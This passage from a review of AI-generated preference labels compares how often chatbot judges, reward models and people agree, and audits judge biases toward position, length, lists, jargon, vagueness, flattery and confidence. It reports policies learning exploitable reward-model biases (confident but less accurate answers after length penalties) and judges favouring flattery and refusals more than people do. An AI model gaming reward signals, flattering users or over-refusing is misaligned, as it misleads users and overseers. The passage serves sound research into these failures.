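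Excluding comparisons in which either judge called a tie left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The percentages imply that the two picked the same winner in about 54% of all comparisons and opposite winners in 10%. Both called a tie in 12%, and only one of them did in the other 24%. Two people picked opposite winners slightly more often, in about 13% of comparisons.

Leaving out ties can also make an unreliable judge look better. Zheng and colleagues took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots their own questions and vote for the better answer. Without ties, an early Claude model agreed with the voters 84% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties, Claude's rate was 53% and GPT-4's was 64%. Claude changed its verdict more often than GPT-4 when the answers swapped places, so more of its comparisons counted as ties and were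 left out of the 84% figure.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) allowed no ties. From 34 crowd workers, they kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and they took the majority vote of three workers on each pair. Another worker's choice matched that majority 66% of the time. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models and prompts, matched it 65% of the time, and one GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time.

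Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three chat benchmarks. Ties counted as a third verdict. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while students agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three students on 68.6% of response pairs, and each student matched the majority of the other two and GPT-4 on 60% to 63%.

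They also tested their reward model, UltraRM, on four datasets of human comparisons. When trained on UltraFeedback alone, it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in an average of 66.8% of comparisons. The best earlier open reward model with results on all four datasets averaged 60.1%. Adding human-labelled training data raised UltraRM's average to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the three datasets that had supplied the extra data, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which had supplied none. UltraRM seems to have learned patterns specific to particular datasets and their raters from the human labels, and little about people's preferences in general.

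### Correcting for chance

If two labellers must each choose A or B, they will agree half the time by guessing. With ties as a third option, they will agree a third of the time. The usual correction puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For UltraFeedback's 59.7%, this gives (0.597 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.40.

| Comparison | Ties | GPT-4 | A person | GPT-4, corrected | A person, corrected |
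|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, with one person | Counted | 66% | 63% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, with one person | Left out | 85% | 81% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| UltraFeedback, with one person | Counted | 59.7% | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback, with a majority of three | Counted | 68.6% | 61.9% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| AlpacaFarm, with a majority of three | Not allowed | 68% | 66% | 0.36 | 0.32 |

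GPT-4 agrees with the majority human choice at almost the same raw rate in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, but after correcting for chance, its rate is nearly 50% higher in UltraFeedback. This correction does not make all studies comparable. Both MT-Bench rows use the same set of votes, yet leaving out ties raises GPT-4's corrected rate from 0.49 to 0.70.

The one-third baseline also assumes that labellers use all three verdicts equally often. On the two benchmarks for which Cui and colleagues give full counts, GPT-4 called a tie about 13% of the time and the students about 19%. Two labellers who called ties at those rates and otherwise picked a winner at random would agree 38% of the time, and the chance-corrected score for 59.7% agreement would then be only 0.35. Cohen's kappa, the best-known statistic of this kind, also calculates chance agreement from how often each labeller actually gives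 each verdict.

### What a perfect labeller would score

Because people disagree, even a perfect labeller cannot agree with all of them. Suppose that on every pair a share q of people prefer the more popular answer, and that raters vote independently. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so if they agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85. A labeller that always chose the more popular answer would agree with a single rater about 85% of the time. No labeller could do better, so a score of 80% on such a dataset is only about five percentage points below the maximum.

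The 85% ceiling assumes that people divide in the same proportion on every pair. If everyone agreed on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, two people would still agree 75% of the time, but a perfect labeller would also agree with one person only 75% of the time, because either label matches just half the people on an evenly split pair. Real datasets fall somewhere between these cases. On MT-Bench, people agreed on 81% of untied votes, which puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% may have been as good as any labeller could achieve.

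The highest possible agreement is greater with a majority than with a single person. At q = 0.85, the majority of three people picks the popular answer 94% of the time, so a perfect labeller, which always picks that answer, matches the majority 94% of the time. A labeller no better than an ordinary rater would also match the majority more often than a single person, at 81% compared with 75%. Part of GPT-4's rise from 59.7% to 68.6% in UltraFeedback is therefore what any competent labeller would show. Agreement with a majority is most informative when compared with how often one more person matches the same majority, which is the baseline Dubois and colleagues used.

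### Harder pairs and separate subjects

The chatbots in the 2023 studies differed widely in quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, built from 16,038 Arena votes that 6,120 people had cast on answers from 20 leading models. GPT-4o picked the same answer as the voter 67.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, and the best dedicated reward model 66.6%.

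These rates are about 20 points below GPT-4's 87% on the earlier Arena votes, even though GPT-4o was the newer model. The answers in this benchmark were closer in quality, and its scoring excluded only the pairs that voters had called ties, whereas Zheng and colleagues also excluded those that the judge had called ties. Each pair has only one vote, so the benchmark has no measure of how often people agree with each other, and it is unknown how far 68% is below the highest achievable rate.

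When a system's choice differs from a voter's, the voter may be wrong, so Frick and colleagues also used questions with checkable answers. They drew many answers to each question from the same model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system preferred the correct answer. Choosing at random would score 50%.

| System | General knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming | Precise instructions |
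|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 81 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 |

Claude 3.5 could hardly tell working code from broken code, while a small reward model did much better. Changing the prompt lowered Claude's mathematics score from 86% to 63%. These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and today's are far stronger at mathematics and programming. Although better models can approach 100% on questions with checkable answers, their agreement with single votes is limited by how much the voters disagree with each other.

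Frick and colleagues then tested which measurements predict a useful reward model. They trained nine versions of one small chatbot, each with a different reward model, and Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing the results. A reward model's agreement with individual human votes best predicted how its chatbot ranked. Some judges reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 leading models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, but among the nine reward models, success at this had almost no relation to training results. A high correlation with a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's labels are good for training. A reward model's performance on its weakest subjects also predicted training results better than its average performance did, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak subject. These conclusions rest on a small sample of nine reward models.

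A percentage score on the newer RewardBench 2 means something different from one on the original RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new prompts from people for *RewardBench 2* and report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the ties group, each case has one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%.

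The format alone could account for much of the drop. If a good answer has a Bradley–Terry strength of 7 and three others have a strength of 1 each, a labeller prefers the good answer to any one of the others 87.5% of the time (7/8). If the same rule extends to all four answers, the labeller picks the good one 70% of the time (7/10), with no change in its ability.

Models' labels also usually match human choices better when the model scores each answer separately than when it chooses between them. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, compared labels from ten 2023 and 2024 models with existing human labels, using samples of 1,000 pairs. The models either scored each answer from 1 to 10 or chose between the two directly, and the team averaged the direct choices over both orders of the answers. For GPT-4, both methods agreed with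 people 74% of the time on helpfulness, but on harmlessness separate scoring agreed 79% of the time and direct choice only 56%. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on separate scores, reached 79% agreement for summaries, 74% for helpfulness and 82% for harmlessness. A well-known comparison of RLAIF with RLHF found a similar rate of 78% for its labeller.

Some of this advantage for separate scoring may come from how ties are handled. Two answers can easily get the same mark out of ten, and if the agreement figures exclude those pairs, they miss the closest decisions. On MT-Bench, where ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 60% of the time when it scored answers separately and 66% when it compared them directly.

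The helpfulness labels come from Anthropic's crowd workers, who agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If two crowd workers also agree at that rate, no labeller can match their choices more than 75% of the time, so Llama's 74% leaves almost no room for improvement. Its 82% on harmlessness would exceed that limit, so either the workers agreed more often about harm or tied scores were left out.

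### A specialist case

In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to support people during panic attacks, when real conversations are nearly impossible to record. GPT-4o played the person in distress and rated up to ten possible replies at each turn for empathy and clear direction. The highest- and lowest-rated replies became a training pair. Three experts then chose the more appropriate reply in 50 of these pairs, shown in random order. The experts' majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of the pairs.

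The experts agreed with one another much less, scoring 0.415 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. That corresponds to about 71% agreement if chance agreement is 50%. Including GPT-4o as a fourth rater raised the score to 0.438, which implies, on the same assumption, that GPT-4o agreed with an individual expert about 73% of the time. Its labels can therefore be considered 88% accurate when compared with the experts as a group, or about 73% accurate when compared with a single expert.

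By the earlier reasoning, a perfect predictor of expert opinion would match a majority of three about 92% of the time, so 88% is a strong result. But it comes from 44 matches out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 76% and 94%. The pairs were also easy to judge, since each compared the best of several replies with the worst. GPT-4o could match the experts much less often when choosing between two fairly good replies.

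### Whether a labeller that agrees like a person can replace one

Zheng and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's agreement rates that chatbot judges are a promising alternative to human evaluation. The rates are well supported, since GPT-4 matched human choices about as often as a person did in all three studies that measured both. Whether its labels can replace human labels in training depends on factors that agreement rates don't measure.

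In AlpacaFarm, people and GPT-4 agreed with human labels at similar rates but made different kinds of error. Dubois and colleagues compared new labels with the majority of three earlier labels from the same source. The new label differed 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for a single GPT-4 prompt. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, the agreement rates imply that a person chose the less popular answer on about 26% of pairs and the best GPT-4 prompt on about 23%. The people's errors were mostly noise, whereas GPT-4 would repeat most of its errors if a developer asked it again.

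The difference also affected training. Chatbots trained on human labels eventually got worse with further optimization, as did those trained on simulated labels with random errors added. The team saw no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt served as both labeller and judge. A developer relying on that experiment would have concluded that optimization could safely go much further than it could with human labels.

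Overall averages can also be close when results on individual benchmarks or types of question differ. When Cui and colleagues compared their own chatbot with rivals on three benchmarks, its average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. But the students gave it a win rate 11 percentage points higher than GPT-4 did on the Evol-Instruct benchmark, and 15 points lower on UltraChat. On reasoning questions, GPT-4 gave the chatbot more losses than the students did. An expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the students'. The expert's percentages fit a sample of 19 questions, or a multiple of 19, so this comparison may be based on very few questions.

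Agreement also depends on the mix of easy and close pairs. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A labeller that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones would score 88% if four-fifths of the pairs were easy, and 67% if only one-fifth were. That 21-point gap is about the same as the difference between the 2023 and 2024 Arena results. A policy in training tends to produce answers of similar quality, so its reward model mostly has to judge close pairs.

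The human baseline depends on whose choices are compared. These studies used employees of one Chinese company, students, Arena visitors, and crowd workers selected because they agreed with the researchers. Dubois and colleagues warn that their small group of workers may not represent wider preferences. If 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones, two random users agree only 52% of the time, which can look like carelessness. A labeller that always prefers the short answer agrees with users 60% of the time. That is above the human baseline and at the ceiling, but the labeller is wrong for the same 40% of users every time. To detect this, researchers would have to report agreement by group, or ask the same people twice to check their consistency.

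Supporters of synthetic labels reasonably point out that the realistic alternative is often one person's vote, and a careless rater adds errors that a labeller tracking the majority would avoid. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 matched the majority more often than any of the students did. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 judgements that differed from their own, people called them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. A confident explanation may have persuaded some of them, but others had probably missed something.

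This advantage is largest over a single rater. If each person picks the popular answer 85% of the time, a labeller that picks it 90% of the time beats any one of them, but a majority vote of three people picks it 94% of the time. Combining chatbots has helped less. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, a group of judges agreed with voters 68.6% of the time, less than a percentage point above GPT-4o alone. In the 2023 Arena data, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 94% to 96% of untied verdicts, but with people on only 83% to 87%. Random variation in the human votes explains some of that gap, and the rest probably comes from mistakes the chatbots share.

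## Which features chatbot labellers over-reward, and whether reward models copy them

Agreement rates measure how often a labeller model makes the same choices as people, but not which kinds of answer its errors favour. The reward model learns a bias only from errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer, such as longer or more flattering ones. Researchers audit labellers for these errors by changing one feature of an answer, keeping its quality the same, and checking whether the labeller's choice changes.

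### How an audit works

Ordinary pairs of answers are hard to use in an audit because they differ in several features at once. Longer answers often contain more information, so a labeller that favours them may be responding to the information rather than their length. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer. In one example, one version names three benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other puts them in a numbered list.

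A chatbot that rewrites an answer may also improve it by accident. To control for this, the team had GPT-4o turn each altered answer back into a plain one, then compared the altered answer with this second rewrite instead of the original.

The researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each of five features, altering one response in each pair: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The researchers recorded how often each model chose the altered version and how often it contradicted the human majority. The human votes are needed because people may have good reasons to prefer a list. An unbiased labeller should choose the altered version about as often as people do, which may be far from half the time.

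These rates count wins and ignore margins, so a high rate is evidence of a consistent preference that may still be weak. For example, a reward model that gave every list a bonus of 0.01 points would choose the list in every otherwise equal pair, although such a small bonus would hardly affect training.

### Position

Users' preferences don't depend on which answer the labeller reads first, so researchers can measure position bias without comparing the labels with human judgements. They submit each pair in both orders and count any change of verdict as an error.

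*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 judges, using pairs from MT-Bench. It measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were off by less than half a percentage point, GPT-5.4 by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. Newer models were not always better. The two-year-old GPT-4o was off by only 4.5 points, less than GPT-5.4.

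A judge can show little position bias on average even when many of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Suppose it chooses whichever answer comes first on a share f of pairs and whichever comes second on a share g. Its departure from an even split is (f − g)/2, but its verdict depends on the order in f + g of the pairs. If f and g are both 15%, the departure is zero, although 30% of the verdicts depend on the order. Qwen's 19-point departure implies that at least 38% of its verdicts depended on the order, ignoring ties.

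Chatbot judges often change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges that had to pick a winner, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24%.

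The bias also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split. On a set of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that order affected the model's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second-placed summary in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the first-placed in both orders for one. Differences in difficulty may explain part of this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, and a policy in training produces many such pairs.

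Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their own verdicts but had the two largest position biases.

Labellers can correct for position bias by having the chatbot judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) recommends this after finding inconsistency rates of 25% to 76% in three small models. It doubles the cost of each label. Shuffling the order at random costs nothing extra and only adds noise to the labels.

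Removing position bias does not always make a judge agree more with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a related bias in which judges marking one answer on a five-point scale favour some marks because of where the prompt lists them. Rotating the list over ten requests evened this out. Rotation clearly improved agreement with people, compared with ten requests in a fixed order, in 8 of 12 tests, all with strongly biased judges. It made no clear difference in the others.

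### Length and formatting

When GPT-4o padded an answer without adding substance, people chose the longer version 34% of the time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose it 60% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 21% of the time, and the reward models chose it 48% of the time. The chatbot judges also favoured padding more than people did, and length was one of the two features on which their choices differed most from people's.

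With lists, however, the reward models mostly agreed with people. Both chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs, the models' strongest preference for any feature, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only 13% of these pairs. For short factual questions like the ones in this test, a reward model that favours lists may simply be predicting accurately what readers like.

More recent work suggests that length bias has shrunk in judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), which they contrast with the large effects reported in 2023. But their test used ordinary answers, so a judge that favours length would show no correlation if the longer answers in the sample happened to be slightly worse. They also used only one set of judging instructions. Settling whether newer judges have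 lost the bias would require altered pairs like those in the 2025 audit.

Reward models can be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each question they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one at 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often.

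Answer length affected the rankings of all five reward models. An older model performed no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was much longer. Several newer models, including some of the best on public benchmarks, more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot.

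### Confidence, flattery and vagueness

To test for a bias towards confidence, Fein and colleagues added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers. A sensible reward model would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. Hedged wrong answers should rank above direct wrong ones because the warning makes them less harmful, but all five models preferred the direct wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

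Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not its answer is correct. The test did not identify the source of this preference. It may come from human raters, who also tend to mark down answers that admit limits.

Chatbot judges differ most clearly from people in how much they favour agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. Each answer had two versions, only one of which validated the user's view and echoed the user's wording. The judges chose this flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs.

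The human figure of 50% comes from paid participants who were reading other people's opinions. Someone who really believed that modern art is lazy might enjoy the agreement more, so actual users may choose it more than 50% of the time. The judges' rate therefore seems better as a prediction of how users would vote than as a measure of what a neutral reader wants.

To test vagueness, the team used questions about language technology research and compared an answer that makes a few specific claims with one that mentions many topics without explaining any. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The judges showed a large gap here too. Because the questions needed expert knowledge, three of the paper's authors supplied the human votes. They had already described vagueness as a flaw, and a reader who wanted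 a quick overview might have voted differently.

### What people value that chatbots don't

Audits test features that researchers already suspect of biasing labels. A complementary approach starts from real conversations and estimates how much each quality of an answer affects its chance of being preferred. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li et al., 2024) used this approach to compare people with 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own position, and clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

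Those results suggest that a chatbot's labels are sometimes better than a user's votes, particularly for factual questions. The finding on agreement seems to contradict the 2025 audit, where judges favoured flattery more than people did, but the studies asked different people. Users in real conversations were judging support for their own views, whereas the audit's participants had no stake in the opinions they read.

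*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that language models also favoured refusing sensitive requests more than people did. It estimates each feature's effect on an answer's win rate while holding length and the other features constant. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about four percentage points.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that language models match human priorities more closely when they evaluate text than when they write it. This supports using chatbots as labellers, but a reward model also learns from the answers in its training pairs, which chatbots usually write too.

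### Three ways a bias gets into a reward model

A reward model may favour a feature because the labeller preferred it, because the better answers in the training data tended to have it, or because the underlying language model already favoured it. Researchers cannot identify the cause by auditing the finished reward model; they have to vary one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

To isolate the labeller's influence, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a bias unrelated to quality. They took answers from UltraFeedback and signed each with a first name associated with one gender and one race. Sixty simulated raters then voted with a known average bias of about 1 point towards women's names, enough for an answer signed with a woman's name to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. The policy signed with women's and men's names equally often before training, but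 chose a woman's name 96% of the time after DPO.

The policy's preference became much stronger than the raters'. Under the usual training objective, a bonus of b multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(b/λ), where λ is the weight of the drift penalty. With b = 1 and λ = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, which turns an even split between two answers into 98% to 2%. A moderate bias in the labeller can therefore lead the policy to favour a feature almost every time.

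The influence of the answers is harder to isolate. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which all four of their reward models had trained on. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would fit those pairs best by adding a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, to the score of the answer with the list. It would learn that bonus even if every label correctly identified the better answer and the better writers happened to use more lists.

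Across the five features, which include length and jargon, the increase in the altered version had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper attributes the difference to patterns in the training data that the models exaggerated. It describes the labels in those data as human, but the Skywork collection combines datasets from several sources, so the result does not show what purely human labels would have produced. The reward models also inherited tendencies from the Gemma and Llama models they were built on.

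### What reward models inherit from their base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how the base model influences a reward model. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gave a full ranking. They then used word lists from psychology to compare two groups of values, agency (individual achievement, with words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family").

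Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, also differed, with the Gemma one scoring versions of "Love" highest and the Llama one scoring versions of "Freedom" highest.

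The base models already showed the same difference before any preference training. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training a language model to be a helpful assistant does little to change its preferences.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and training settings. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ranked the words again. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

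The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but with around 100,000 pairs the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models largely disappeared. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with the others. The one-pair-per-prompt version of UltraFeedback has fewer than 100,000 pairs, so a reward model trained on it will probably keep some of its base model's leanings.

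With some training methods, larger datasets may not be enough to remove the base model's influence. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a technique that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

The experiment does not show how much these leanings affect full-length answers, and it did not test whether Llama's or Gemma's ranking is closer to what people think. It does show that two developers can train on the same labels and get reward models that disagree on values, so using labels from people would not remove this source of bias either.

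### Human raters like long answers too

A common objection to these audits is that people have the same weaknesses, and public data from human raters partly support this. The MultiPref dataset records the individual votes of 227 people, with four people comparing each pair of answers. Ferrara and colleagues found that an answer at least one and a half times as long as the other won about 73% of the time. Answers formatted with Markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings and lists, won at about the same rate.

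Training on these human votes with DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) and a larger model's from 310 to 378. Replacing a chatbot labeller with people would therefore not have prevented long answers. The models' use of Markdown hardly changed.

A preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, because longer answers may be better. People chose the much longer answer 73% of the time in MultiPref, but only 34% of the time in the audit where the extra length was deliberate padding. The raters and questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people like length mostly when it adds content. The reward models were worse at telling content from padding, and chose the padded version 60% of the time.

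Votes alone cannot settle how much of a preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues give each rater k a personal bonus b_k for answers with a particular feature, so that

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b_k·(z_A − z_B))

Here z is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one analyst says that length is worthless and every rater overvalues it by 1 point, while another says that length is worth 1 point and the raters are unbiased. Both predict the same votes. We can estimate from the votes how raters differ from one another, but someone has to decide how long the policy's answers should be.

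With a single labeller model, there are no other raters to compare it with, so b cannot be estimated from the votes. But the model's bias is easier to measure by experiment, because a chatbot can judge thousands of altered pairs at little cost.

BA-DPO, the method in the paper's title, estimates the bonuses during training and keeps their shared part out of the policy. By default, it assumes the starting model had the right amount of the feature. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the planted names. On MultiPref it removed about half of the added length, and the policy's implicit scores were then almost as accurate on pairs of similar length as on pairs that clearly differed in length. R-DPO, an older length correction, removed 77% to 89% of the added length but left the policy preferring the shorter answer. BA-DPO only corrects features that the developer names in advance.

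People and chatbots judge flattery and padding differently, at least when the people are not judging praise of their own views. Using human labels would change what a reward model learns about those two features, but would make much less difference to what it learns about lists.

### Correcting a bias with new training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which applies the method of an audit to training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

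| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered answer | Change in how often models contradicted people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

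The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and the models' average scores on the RewardBench test barely changed. For length, the models chose the padded version less often but did not clearly agree more with people. The last two rows, for lists and flattery, suggest overcorrection, although both intervals include zero. Before the correction, the reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so there was little to correct. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, which trains a model to penalise it everywhere.

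A combined version for length, jargon and vagueness also worked. The models chose padding 45% of the time, down from 60%, compared with 34% for people. They chose jargon about 23% of the time, down from 48%, compared with 21% for people. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. For each model, they averaged the internal state over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that component from the state before the final layer turned it into a score. Afterwards, each model scored the direct answer higher on questions it would have got right and the hedged answer higher on questions it would have got wrong. The same method reduced length and position biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for flattery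 or for bias towards particular chatbots' writing styles, which no single direction seems to capture.

### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can strengthen the policy's bias toward another. Suppose a reward model scores answers by r + 0.5L + 0.5C, where r is quality, L is length and C is confident tone. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and quality is independent of the other two. Hedging makes answers longer and less confident, so suppose length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Best-of-16 sampling then raises quality by 1.58 standard deviations and length and confidence by 0.39 each.

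Removing length from the score leaves r + 0.5C. Quality still rises by 1.58, but length falls by 0.39 and the rise in confidence doubles to 0.79, so users would get answers that are shorter, no better, and more overconfident than before length was removed. Someone who audited the new score by changing length alone would consider the fix a complete success, because length no longer affects the score.

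Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a harmful version of this in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. They did four runs with no length penalty and four with each of two per-token penalties, which they subtracted from the reward model's score.

With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged.

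The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, but how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy shifted to confident wording because the reward model also rewards it. But hedges and intermediate reasoning are also among the easiest text to cut, so a length penalty could remove them even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward model corrected for both length and confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

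A correction that works on average can still fail for individual prompts, which matters because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the four newest reward models then tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and for three of them this length effect was stronger than the original one. For one model, best-of-n accuracy on mathematics questions fell by 3.6 points. Removing an internal direction worked better, and still improved results for four of five reward models.

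R-DPO produced a similar substitution on the human votes in MultiPref. At its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share using Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome of a correction also depends on which answers the policy writes when trained against the corrected reward, and these vary with the starting model. The researchers examined 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend running best-of-n or a short round of training with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the new answers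 alongside accuracy.

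## Reward models trained on AI labels, human labels and both

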